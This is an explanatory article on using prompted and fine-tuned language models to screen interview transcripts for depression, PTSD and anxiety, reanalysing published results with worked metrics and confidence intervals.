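# Comparing general-purpose and small fine-tuned language models on mental-health risk screening: accuracy, recall and the cost of missed cases

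## How screening models work and how their errors are counted

Mental-health screening sorts a large group of people, most of them well, so that clinicians can look more closely at a few. The usual tool is a questionnaire. Researchers now also test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. The model reads an interview transcript, social media post, clinical note or chat message and either flags the person as possibly at risk or doesn't. There is room for a better tool, since clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression, according to an estimate in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care.

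Mental-health risk screening can use a general-purpose model or a small fine-tuned one. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task and is given this one through written instructions. A small fine-tuned model has had further training on labelled examples of this one task. Both will miss some people who are ill and flag some who are not. Because most people in a screened group are not ill, the cases a model misses may barely lower its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are right.

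### Screening, diagnosis and prediction

The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares screening to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who stay behind have a higher chance of having the condition, so the health service offers them further tests. Some of them will turn out to be well, and some of the people who passed through will turn out to be ill.

Diagnosis comes after screening. A clinician works out whether the person meets the criteria for a disorder, how severe it is and what else is going on, and the USPSTF wants every positive screen to lead to such an assessment. Researchers also use diagnoses as reference labels, the answers against which they score a model. These labels vary a lot in quality. A structured clinical interview gives a strong label, a questionnaire score gives a weaker one, and a stranger's reading of a social media post is weaker still.

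Predicting a future suicide attempt is a different and much harder task because the attempt has not happened yet. The USPSTF recommends screening adults for depression but finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. *American Family Physician* reprinted both positions unchanged in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026). NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* calls prediction tools and low, medium or high risk labels flawed because suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. It reports that, among people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, staff had rated four in five as low or no risk at the last contact, which is equivalent to a detection rate of 20%.

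Software has not obviously done better. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms caught 45% or 46% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The researchers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening.

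That conclusion applies only partly to language models that read what a person has written. Someone who writes that they have a suicide plan is describing their present state, and detecting that statement should be easier than predicting a death within the next year. But researchers use "suicide risk" for both, so it is worth checking what the label records each time.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

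Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, tested general-purpose and small fine-tuned models on the same set of interviews. They gave the general-purpose models a short prompt that included the participant's words and assigned the model the role of assistant to mental health professionals. They asked whether there were signs of a psychiatric disorder and told the model to answer yes or no on a single line, without explanation.

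Prompting involves no training, so the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay as the developer left them. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only instructions, while few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples. The models in this case were GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, which means that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

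Prompting is quick and needs labelled data only to check the results. But a bare yes or no gives the user little control, because the model's training and the prompt's wording set the threshold between them. A clinic that wants more caution has to reword the prompt and test again.

### Training a small model

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further on a collection of texts with known labels. The model produces a probability for each text, and the training program compares it with the label and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The program usually goes through the whole collection several times.

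The small model is often an encoder, which turns text into numbers and does not generate text. RoBERTa, the encoder that Zhu and colleagues used, dates from 2019. Its base version has 125 million parameters, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of 768 numbers for each token. It also computes a list for a special marker at the start of the text, and after training, that list serves as a summary of the whole text.

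A classification head then turns the summary into a decision. In its simplest form the head is a logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the summary, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their item-by-item products, and b is a single adjustable number. If the probability exceeds the decision threshold, often 0.5, the model flags the text. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. A model that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Zhu and colleagues also tried heads with one or two extra layers, known as multilayer perceptrons.

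Encoders of this generation cannot process much text at once. RoBERTa's limit is about 512 tokens, and the interviews averaged 2,955 words. The researchers therefore split each transcript into overlapping chunks, encoded each chunk separately, and combined the resulting vectors by taking either the average or the largest value in each position.

Training only the head and leaving the encoder unchanged takes little compute, but the summary then reflects what the encoder learned from general text, which may not include much about how depressed people talk. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 125 million parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a middle option. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* because retraining and storing every parameter of a very large model for each task had become impractical.

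Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. Call one of these grids W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W₀, so it can be added to W₀, but training sets only r × (d + k) numbers instead of the d × k set in full fine-tuning. For a 768 by 768 grid with r = 8, that is 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%. The percentage falls as the grid grows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a width of 4,096, where it would be 0.4% with the same r.

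The number r is the rank. Matrix A reduces the incoming list to r numbers and B expands them again, so r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the model's behaviour. With r = 1, every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions, and their results support this for the tasks they tried. On a set of general language tests, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 when LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters and 86.4 with full fine-tuning.

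B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. Adding BA permanently to W₀ after training lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

LoRA also works on models that generate text. Zhu and colleagues applied it to both LLaMA-3-8B and RoBERTa, at ranks of 8, 16 and 32. The main difference between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one is that training on labelled examples has changed the fine-tuned model's parameters; the architecture is secondary. LoRA saves memory and storage, but it does not remove the need for labelled examples. A model trained on data from only a few dozen depressed people is still limited by that small sample, and Zhu and colleagues list their small dataset among the study's limitations.

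### The four outcomes

However a screener works inside, each of its answers falls into one of four boxes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **True case** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): a missed case |
| **Not a case** | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 are depressed. The prevalence, or share of true cases in the group, is 5%. Program A flags nobody, so it misses all 50 cases and is right about the other 950 people. Program B flags 80% of the depressed people and correctly clears 90% of the others. It finds 40 cases, misses 10, and raises 95 false alarms.

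The usual measures are all different ways of boiling the four boxes down to one number:

| Measure | Formula | Program A (flags nobody) | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 95% | 89.5% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 29.6% |
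| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 85% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0 | 0.45 |

The program that flags nobody is five and a half percentage points more accurate than program B. Compared with flagging nobody, program B gains 40 correct answers by finding cases but loses 95 by raising false alarms. In general, a screener is more accurate than flagging nobody only when its true positives outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision is above one half. Very few screening tools reach that level in an ordinary population.

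The standard depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, is probably less accurate than a program that flags nobody. According to the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), the nine-question form has a recall and specificity of 85% at its usual cutoff. About 7.8% of American adults had a major depressive episode in 2019. If the same share of a screened group were depressed, the questionnaire would be 85% accurate, compared with 92% for a program that flagged nobody. Roughly two thirds of the questionnaire's flags would be false alarms. The task force still recommends screening adults for depression, concluding with moderate certainty that it has a moderate net benefit. It stresses that people who screen positive need further evaluation and, where appropriate, care.

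Recall and specificity each use only one row of the table of outcomes, so neither is much use alone. For example, a program that flags everybody has perfect recall. F1 is meant to fix this by combining recall with precision. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so excellent recall cannot make up for terrible precision. F1 does not include true negatives.

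F1 also depends on which group counts as positive. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give the example of 91 sick people and 9 healthy ones. A classifier that finds 90 of the sick people scores an F1 of 0.95 even though it wrongly flags all 9 healthy people. This matters for research on social media, where researchers may well have collected more distressed posts than ordinary ones.

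Averaged F1 scores can also be misleadingly high. Some researchers compute F1 separately for cases and non-cases, then average the two. Program A scores 0.49 if the average weights both classes equally ("macro" F1), but 0.93 if it weights each class by its size ("weighted" F1).

Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to +1 and is high only when a classifier does well on both cases and non-cases. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a program that flags nobody, and they argue for treating this as 0 too. Their classifier with the F1 of 0.95 has an MCC of −0.03. In another example, closer to screening, a classifier finds 2 of 11 sick people and wrongly flags 1 of 89 healthy people. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is 0.31.

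The MCC is a better summary than accuracy, but its score stays the same if the labels "case" and "non-case" are swapped. It therefore cannot reflect the view that missing a depressed person is worse than wrongly flagging a healthy one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two conditions. First, a model that gives the true probabilities should never score worse, on average, than one that gives wrong ones. Second, the measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of each kind of mistake. F1 was the only measure that failed both conditions.

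One measure that Van Calster and colleagues prefer is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures how well a model ranks people, it doesn't show how many cases the model misses at the threshold used in practice. Van Calster and colleagues also accept that no AUROC value is high enough to prove a model useful. For comparing missed cases, recall and specificity reported together, along with the number of cases behind them, are more informative than any single score.

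### Why precision falls when cases are rare

Recall and specificity describe how a model treats cases and non-cases separately, so in principle they stay put when the mix of people changes. (In practice they can move, since the cases in a hospital are often sicker than the cases in a school.) Precision always depends on the mix, and the dependence is simple to derive. Write p for the prevalence. A share p of the group are true cases, and the model flags a fraction of them equal to its recall, so true positives make up p × recall of everybody screened. The remaining 1 − p are not cases, and the model wrongly flags a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

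precision = (p × recall) / [p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Here is what happens to program B when it screens 10,000 people at four levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 66.7% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 950 | 29.6% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 999 | 0.8% | 0.02 |

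As prevalence falls, the number of cases to find drops sharply, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone is a non-case in all but the top row. At 20% prevalence the clinic sees one false alarm for every two cases it finds, and at 0.1% it sees about 125 for each case. F1 drops from 0.73 to 0.02 even though the program is the same, so an F1 from a dataset with many cases cannot be compared with an F1 from a dataset with few.

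Medical researchers often express the same relationship in odds. Dividing recall by (1 − specificity) gives the positive likelihood ratio, which is 8 for program B. Multiplying the odds of being a case before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. Spittal and colleagues calculated how often a flag from a test with a ratio of 8 would be right in real populations. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and a flag for repeat self-harm would be right 60% of the time. In the same group, 2% die by suicide within a year, and a flag for suicide would be right 14% of the time. In the general population, fewer than one in a thousand flags for suicide would be right.

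Even a very accurate model can have low precision when the outcome is rare. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier calculation for a test with 99% recall and 99% specificity. In a population where 20 people in 100,000 die by suicide, the test's precision would be about 2%.

Precision figures from research datasets can therefore be misleading. A common design recruits equal numbers of cases and healthy controls, which fixes the prevalence at 50%. Program B would have a precision of 89% in such a study. Spittal and colleagues warn that high precision in this literature may result from the study design. Putting the study's recall and specificity into the formula, along with the prevalence where the screener will be used, gives a corrected figure.

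### What a dozen cases can tell

A second difficulty with rare conditions is that a test set may contain very few cases. Zhu and colleagues held back a fifth of their 553 participants for testing, and their fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a recall of 0.786 for depression. All the depression recalls they report for RoBERTa are multiples of one fourteenth, to within rounding, which suggests that the test set contained 14 depressed people and that the model found 11 of them. If so, finding one more person would have raised its recall to 0.857, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.714.

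A confidence interval puts a range on this. The textbook shortcut for a 95% interval takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

0.786 ± 1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 14) = 0.786 ± 0.215

This runs from 57% to slightly over 100%, which is impossible, and the shortcut is known to be unreliable with so few cases. The Wilson interval is a standard repair. With x for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, it is:

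[x + z²/2n ± z × √(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With x = 11/14 and n = 14, the interval is (0.923 ± 0.255) / 1.274, or 52% to 92%. The data are therefore about equally consistent with a model that misses nearly half of depressed people and one that misses one in twelve. Across 47 studies with 11,234 participants, the PHQ-9's recall is 85%, with an interval of 79% to 89%. That interval lies inside RoBERTa's, so these figures are not enough to tell whether the model is better or worse than the questionnaire.

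More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. If the model had found 110 of 140 cases, the interval would be 71% to 85%. Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 260 cases, which at 5% prevalence means giving about 5,200 people a diagnostic interview. Few research groups can afford this. They can recruit extra cases, which narrows the interval for recall but measures precision on a mix of people no clinic would see, or they can test on a realistic group and estimate recall from about a dozen cases.

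## Clinical interviews: GPT-4.1 Mini, LLaMA 3 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa

Recorded interviews paired with clinicians' diagnoses are close to the best data a screening study can have, and few research groups have many of them. Researchers at Kent State University in Ohio have about 555. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues used them to compare two general-purpose models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa found most of the depressed people in its test set, while GPT-4.1 Mini missed most of those it was given. But the small model's advantage is much less clear when the published rates are converted into the number of people each model flagged.

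### The interviews and the diagnoses

The participants came from several studies of people dealing with stressful events, such as trauma, chronic illness or strain at work. Their average age was 39, and about half were women. According to the 2025 paper, each person answered five open questions in a fixed order, about what they had done the day before, a recent difficult experience, how they had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a positive one. They could talk for up to three minutes on each, which gave about 15 minutes of speech per person.

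None of the questions are about symptoms. A model has to infer depression from the way someone talks about topics like mowing the lawn or fighting a house fire, and some depressed people may show no sign of it in 15 minutes. This probably limits the recall that any model can achieve.

The reference labels are strong because clinicians with master's degrees separately gave each participant the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which works through the official criteria for each disorder. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports that 81 people (14.6%) had depression, 125 (22.5%) had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 150 (27.0%) had an anxiety disorder. Just over half, 286 people, had at least one current disorder. These rates are well above those in the general population, so precision will be higher here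 than in an ordinary clinic.

### How each model handled a transcript

The two prompted models were GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, from April 2024. For LLaMA, the researchers split each transcript into overlapping chunks of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, ran the prompt on every chunk and averaged the results into one decision per person. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

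For the fine-tuned models, the data were split 80/20 by person into training and test sets, so nobody's speech appeared in both. LLaMA's training also used upsampling, which repeats examples from the rarer class until both classes are equally common, so that the model can't do well in training by always answering no. Upsampling adds no new people, though, and the training set had only about 60 depressed participants.

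### How many depressed people each model found

Zhu and colleagues report accuracy, recall and F1 without the underlying counts, but the three rates together determine them. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a recall of 0.284 among 81 depressed people means 23 found and 58 missed. Rearranging the formula for F1 then gives the false alarms:

false alarms = 2TP/F1 − 2TP − FN = 46/0.380 − 46 − 58 ≈ 17

With 58 missed cases and 17 false alarms, 480 of 555 answers are correct, or 86.5%, which matches the published accuracy. The same method gives whole numbers for the other models, so the counts below are derived but probably exact. The 2025 paper gives its sample size as 555 in some places and 553 in others, and the LLaMA results fit 553.

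| Model | People scored | Depressed | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | 555 | 81 | 23 | 58 | 17 | 86.5% | 85.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 553 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 424 | 22.4% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, chain-of-thought | 553 | 80 | 31 | 49 | 158 | 62.6% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B with LoRA | 111 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 71.2% | 83.8% |
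| RoBERTa with LoRA | 100 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 33 | 64.0% | 86.0% |

GPT-4.1 Mini is the only model here that is more accurate than flagging nobody, and only by six correct answers out of 555. It flagged 40 people and was right about 23 of them, which is good precision for a screener, but it missed 72% of the depressed participants. A model this cautious would be a poor first filter, despite its 86.5% accuracy.

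LLaMA, by contrast, flagged 499 of the 553 people, and 15.0% of those were depressed, compared with 14.5% of the whole group. It caught 75 of the 80 depressed participants, a recall of 94%, but choosing 499 people at random would have caught about 72. Its high recall therefore comes almost entirely from flagging nearly everybody.

Chain-of-thought prompting removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the correct flags. Even after LoRA fine-tuning, LLaMA identified only a third of the depressed people in its test set, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the fine-tuned RoBERTa's better recall.

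### One set of answers, scored against three disorders

LLaMA's results are also odd because the rates imply the same total number of flags for all three disorders. For depression, they imply 75 correct flags and 424 false alarms, for PTSD 120 and 379, and for anxiety 140 and 359. Each pair adds up to 499. The totals also match across disorders in the other setups, at 535 with chunks of 512 tokens, 443 with chunks of 2,048, and 189 with chain-of-thought prompting.

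This is probably because LLaMA answered one question per person and Zhu and colleagues scored that answer against three different labels. They print only one prompt for the experiment, a question about whether there are "signs of a psychiatric disorder" that names no specific disorder. They call it the standard prompt for all models and disorders, but also describe GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts as tailored to each disorder. GPT-4.1 Mini's totals do differ by disorder, with 40 flags for depression and about 27 for PTSD.

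If this is right, the two general-purpose models were given different tasks. About half the participants had some disorder, so many of LLaMA's false alarms for depression may have been correct answers to its prompt. The count of 424 false alarms is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform if asked about depression. LLaMA would still not be a good screener, since at least 213 of its 499 flags must have gone to people with no current diagnosis.

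It also undercuts the paper's suggestion, based on higher recall with shorter chunks, that focused passages make illness easier to detect. Recall for depression rose from 85% with the longest chunks to 95% with the shortest, but the share of all participants flagged rose from 80% to 97%. With the shortest chunks, LLaMA flagged depressed people slightly less often than everyone else.

### RoBERTa's fourteen cases

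The researchers could score the prompted models on every participant, but could score RoBERTa only on people it had not been trained on. RoBERTa's results are consistent with a test set of 100 people, and the fine-tuned LLaMA's with one of 111, a fifth of the sample, so even the two fine-tuned models do not seem to have been scored on the same test set.

Sample size alone does not explain why RoBERTa found more. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall has a 95% interval of 20% to 39%, and RoBERTa's, wide as it is, starts at 52%. The bigger worry is how the researchers arrived at RoBERTa's figure. They trained the model with LoRA at three ranks and obtained three very different screeners. The counts are again derived:

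| LoRA rank | Depressed people found (of 14) | False alarms (of 86) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 42 | 22% |
| 16 | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| 32 | 11 | 33 | 25% |

Recall is 0.857, 0.286 and 0.786 across the three ranks, with the lowest value at the middle rank. Rank probably doesn't explain this drop, since a model with intermediate flexibility should have intermediate recall. Precision is nearly the same in all three versions, which suggests that they differ mainly in how many people they flag. Chance differences between training runs could easily cause this when the model has so few depressed people to learn from. Repeating each run several times would show whether chance is the cause, but the paper gives only one result per rank.

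The overall comparison uses rank 32 for depression and rank 16 for PTSD and anxiety, in each case the rank with the best F1 on the test set. Choosing settings from test results tends to overstate a model's performance, so researchers usually choose them using data from people not used for training or testing. If the comparison had used rank 16 throughout, RoBERTa would have found 29% of the depressed participants, about the same as GPT-4.1 Mini's 28%, but would have wrongly flagged 15% of the people without depression, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

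GPT-4.1 Mini flags people more cautiously than RoBERTa, so it is fairer to compare them at the same false-alarm rate. If a clinic used GPT-4.1 Mini's flags and then flagged more people at random until it matched the 38% false-alarm rate of RoBERTa at rank 32, it would catch about 54% of the depressed people. RoBERTa caught 79%, so it is probably detecting real signs of depression in the interviews, though 54% is still just inside the confidence interval for its result.

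The evidence for anxiety is a little better, because the test set had 33 cases. RoBERTa found 18 of them and raised 13 false alarms among the other 67 people. For PTSD, it found 9 of 14 cases with 17 false alarms, while GPT-4.1 Mini found about 24 of 125 with three or four false alarms. Across disorders, RoBERTa fairly consistently finds a larger share of cases but wrongly flags many more people.

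### The figures in the abstract

The 2025 abstract reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" for PTSD, but no single model came close to both. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, reached 89% accuracy using text summaries from a larger version of RoBERTa. It found 4 of 14 people with PTSD and raised one false alarm. The prompted LLaMA with 512-token chunks reached 98% recall, but its accuracy was 25%.

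The abstract also reports accuracy above 80% for every disorder. For anxiety, this depends on GPT-4.1 Mini's figure of 0.865, which cannot be right. The same row gives a recall of 0.284, meaning the model missed about 72% of the anxious participants. Since 27% of all participants were anxious, those misses alone make about 19% of its answers wrong, so its accuracy can be at most 81% even with no false alarms. Both figures are identical to the ones for depression, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The follow-up puts GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy for anxiety at 0.72, the same as the next-best figure for anxiety in the 2025 comparison, from RoBERTa.

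The LoRA results seem to contain a second copying error. RoBERTa's figures for anxiety at rank 8 are the same as those for PTSD, and the recall of 0.643 does not correspond to any whole number of people out of 33. Neither error affects the depression counts, where the published rates are consistent with one another.

### Five general-purpose models on the same interviews

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues re-examined the 555 interviews using LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the newest model, from August 2025. This time, each prompt named one condition and asked for an explanation of two or three sentences, followed by a yes or no. The researchers did not include a fine-tuned model, so the follow-up cannot confirm or refute RoBERTa's advantage.

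Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The first row of this table is calculated from the number of people with each diagnosis:

| | Anxiety | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nobody | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
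| GPT-4o Mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

For anxiety, no model was more accurate than flagging nobody. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a coin toss, ran from 0.16 to 0.38, so the models extracted some information from the interviews, but not much. The counts in the 2025 paper give coefficients of 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Mini on depression and 0.28 for RoBERTa at rank 32. The coefficient is higher for GPT-4.1 Mini even though it missed 58 of 81 depressed people, which is a good reason not to choose a screener by that number alone.

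LLaMA 3's accuracy for depression was 0.80, up from 0.22 in the earlier paper. The follow-up does not give the model's size, so the two papers may have used different models. Still, such a large increase is consistent with the idea that a vague question caused much of LLaMA's poor performance in 2025.

A newer model was not reliably better. GPT-5 Mini was significantly better than GPT-4.1 Mini at detecting any disorder, but the two did not differ significantly on depression, PTSD or anxiety. Models from the same company can also err in opposite directions. GPT-4o Mini was 49% accurate for anxiety, which amounts to about 283 mistakes. Only 150 participants had an anxiety disorder, so at least 130 or so of those mistakes were false alarms. A clinic that updated its model could go from flagging too many people to flagging too few, even with the same prompt.

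All five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women, and LLaMA 3 had the widest gap, at 0.89 and 0.72. Differences in prevalence may explain these gaps, because depression is generally more common in women and a model that misses most cases will be less accurate in a group with more of them. Recall for each sex would better show whether the models are worse at recognising depression in women.

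Differences by race depended on the model. For anxiety, DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.63 among White participants and 0.48 among non-White participants. GPT-5 Mini's was 0.69 and 0.56, while GPT-4.1 Mini's was 0.71 in both groups. For any disorder, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o Mini did slightly better with non-White participants. Only about a fifth of the sample was not White, and the researchers treat these comparisons as descriptive. They found no consistent pattern by age.

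### Symptoms, coping and missed cases

In the follow-up, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues examined why GPT-4.1 Mini missed people. The model might have failed to identify symptoms, or it might have mentioned them and still answered no. The researchers searched its written explanations, or rationales, for language about symptoms, impairment in daily life, and "protective context", which covers coping, support from family and friends, and signs that the person is functioning well.

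Among people with a diagnosis, the researchers then compared the rationales for cases the model had found with those for cases it had missed. The table gives the average number of matching terms per rationale, with found cases first. Differences in bold remained significant after the researchers corrected for twelve comparisons.

| | Symptoms | Impairment | Protective context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | **3.52 / 4.20** | 0.39 / 0.22 | **0.74 / 1.28** |
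| Depression | 3.35 / 3.69 | **0.57 / 0.16** | 0.78 / 1.33 |
| PTSD | **4.67 / 6.34** | 0.46 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 1.17 |
| Any disorder | **4.07 / 2.83** | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.31 / 1.79 |

For anxiety and PTSD, the model's rationales contained more symptom terms for people it missed than for those it correctly identified. The researchers take this to mean that the model often lists the symptoms but gives them less weight because the person seems to be coping. For depression, missed cases differed in that their rationales rarely mentioned impairment.

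A second analysis, which used logistic regressions on all participants, gave a similar result. Protective language was associated with a lower chance of the model answering yes in all four tasks, and impairment with a higher chance for each of the three named disorders. This would be a serious weakness in a screener, because many people who go to work and have a loving family still meet the criteria for a disorder.

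The interview questions may contribute to the problem. One of the five asks how the participant coped and another asks for a happy memory, so almost everyone gives the model something reassuring to cite. Another version of the questions, used with a community group and shown in the follow-up's appendix, asks about a time when the person felt accepted or supported.

The claim about symptoms is weaker than the one about coping because the researchers describe their measure as the number of keywords matched in each rationale. Their example of a rationale that ends in a no includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness" (anhedonia is the loss of pleasure). All three terms are on the list of symptom keywords, so a plain count would include three symptoms that the participant doesn't have. A model's explanation of a negative answer will naturally list symptoms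 it did not find, which could produce high symptom counts for missed cases even where the model had detected none.

Paying attention to coping may be reasonable, because people whom the model described as coping were somewhat less likely to be ill. When the researchers ran the same regressions on the SCID diagnoses, protective language was again associated with no disorder, though the language predicted the diagnoses less well than it predicted the model's answers. A prompt that told the model to ignore coping might therefore find more cases but also produce more false alarms, much like lowering a threshold. The follow-up did not test such a prompt.

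The researchers warn that the rationales are generated text, not evidence of the model's internal reasoning. The prompt asks for the explanation before the answer, so the explanation can influence the yes or no that follows. But a model can also write a plausible reason that has little to do with what drove its decision. The safest reading is that reassuring language in a rationale is a warning sign of a missed case, whatever caused the model to write it.

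### Newer models and other interviews

No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on interviews like these where the diagnoses came from a structured clinical interview. Several 2026 studies meet some of these conditions, and one again compares a general-purpose model with trained classifiers, on far more cases.

*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) used 1,108 recordings of ordinary visits to primary care doctors in the Seattle area from 2002 to 2006. The reference label was a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which 253 of the patients had. The general-purpose model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers asked it for the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression, rather than a yes or no, so they could choose a threshold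 afterwards.

At the threshold with the best F1, GPT-OSS had a recall of 0.739 and a precision of 0.398. It found about 187 of the 253 patients, with about 283 false alarms. The researchers also fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder that can read 4,096 tokens at once. It had similar recall (0.756) but lower precision (0.348). GPT-OSS also ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.774 against ModernBERT's 0.664. A simple logistic regression on counts of different types of words also ranked patients much better than ModernBERT, with an AUROC of 0.742.

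This is nearly the reverse of the Kent State result. The label is weaker and the conversations are different, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that much of GPT-4.1 Mini's low recall was due to the yes-or-no format. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold for GPT-OSS using the same patients they scored it on, so a clinic that had to set one in advance would probably do a little worse.

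The two kinds of model performed almost equally well on PTSD in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), which used recorded accounts from 1,437 people who also rated their own symptoms. GPT-5's estimates, from a prompt without examples, had a correlation of 0.441 with those ratings, compared with 0.421 for a trained model built on RoBERTa. Combining a trained model with prompted ones worked best. Leaving definitions and background out of the prompt could cut accuracy by up to 40%. Because the study estimated severity, it did not count missed cases.

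Some general-purpose models flag risk more readily than GPT-4.1 Mini. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group led by a different Zhu, tested 11 open-weight models on interviews that ask directly about unusual thoughts and perceptions. The best, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from December 2024, caught 93% of the interviews that met the criteria for high risk but correctly cleared only 58% of the rest. Experts examined the 15 worst errors and found that in about half, the model had treated ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as symptoms. Asking about symptoms gives a model much more to flag, and the model here also rated each symptom separately before a fixed rule turned the ratings into a decision.

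Some newer models have been cautious in such detailed ratings too. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, gave ten models the transcripts of three interviews in which a trained actor played a patient. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, agreed with an expert panel on 72% of 100 items, compared with 68% for the average clinician. GPT-5.1's most common error was to mark an absent symptom as impossible to assess, while clinicians were more inclined to infer a symptom. The clinicians had watched the full video and the models had only text, which accounts for part of the difference. Three acted interviews are also a very small sample.

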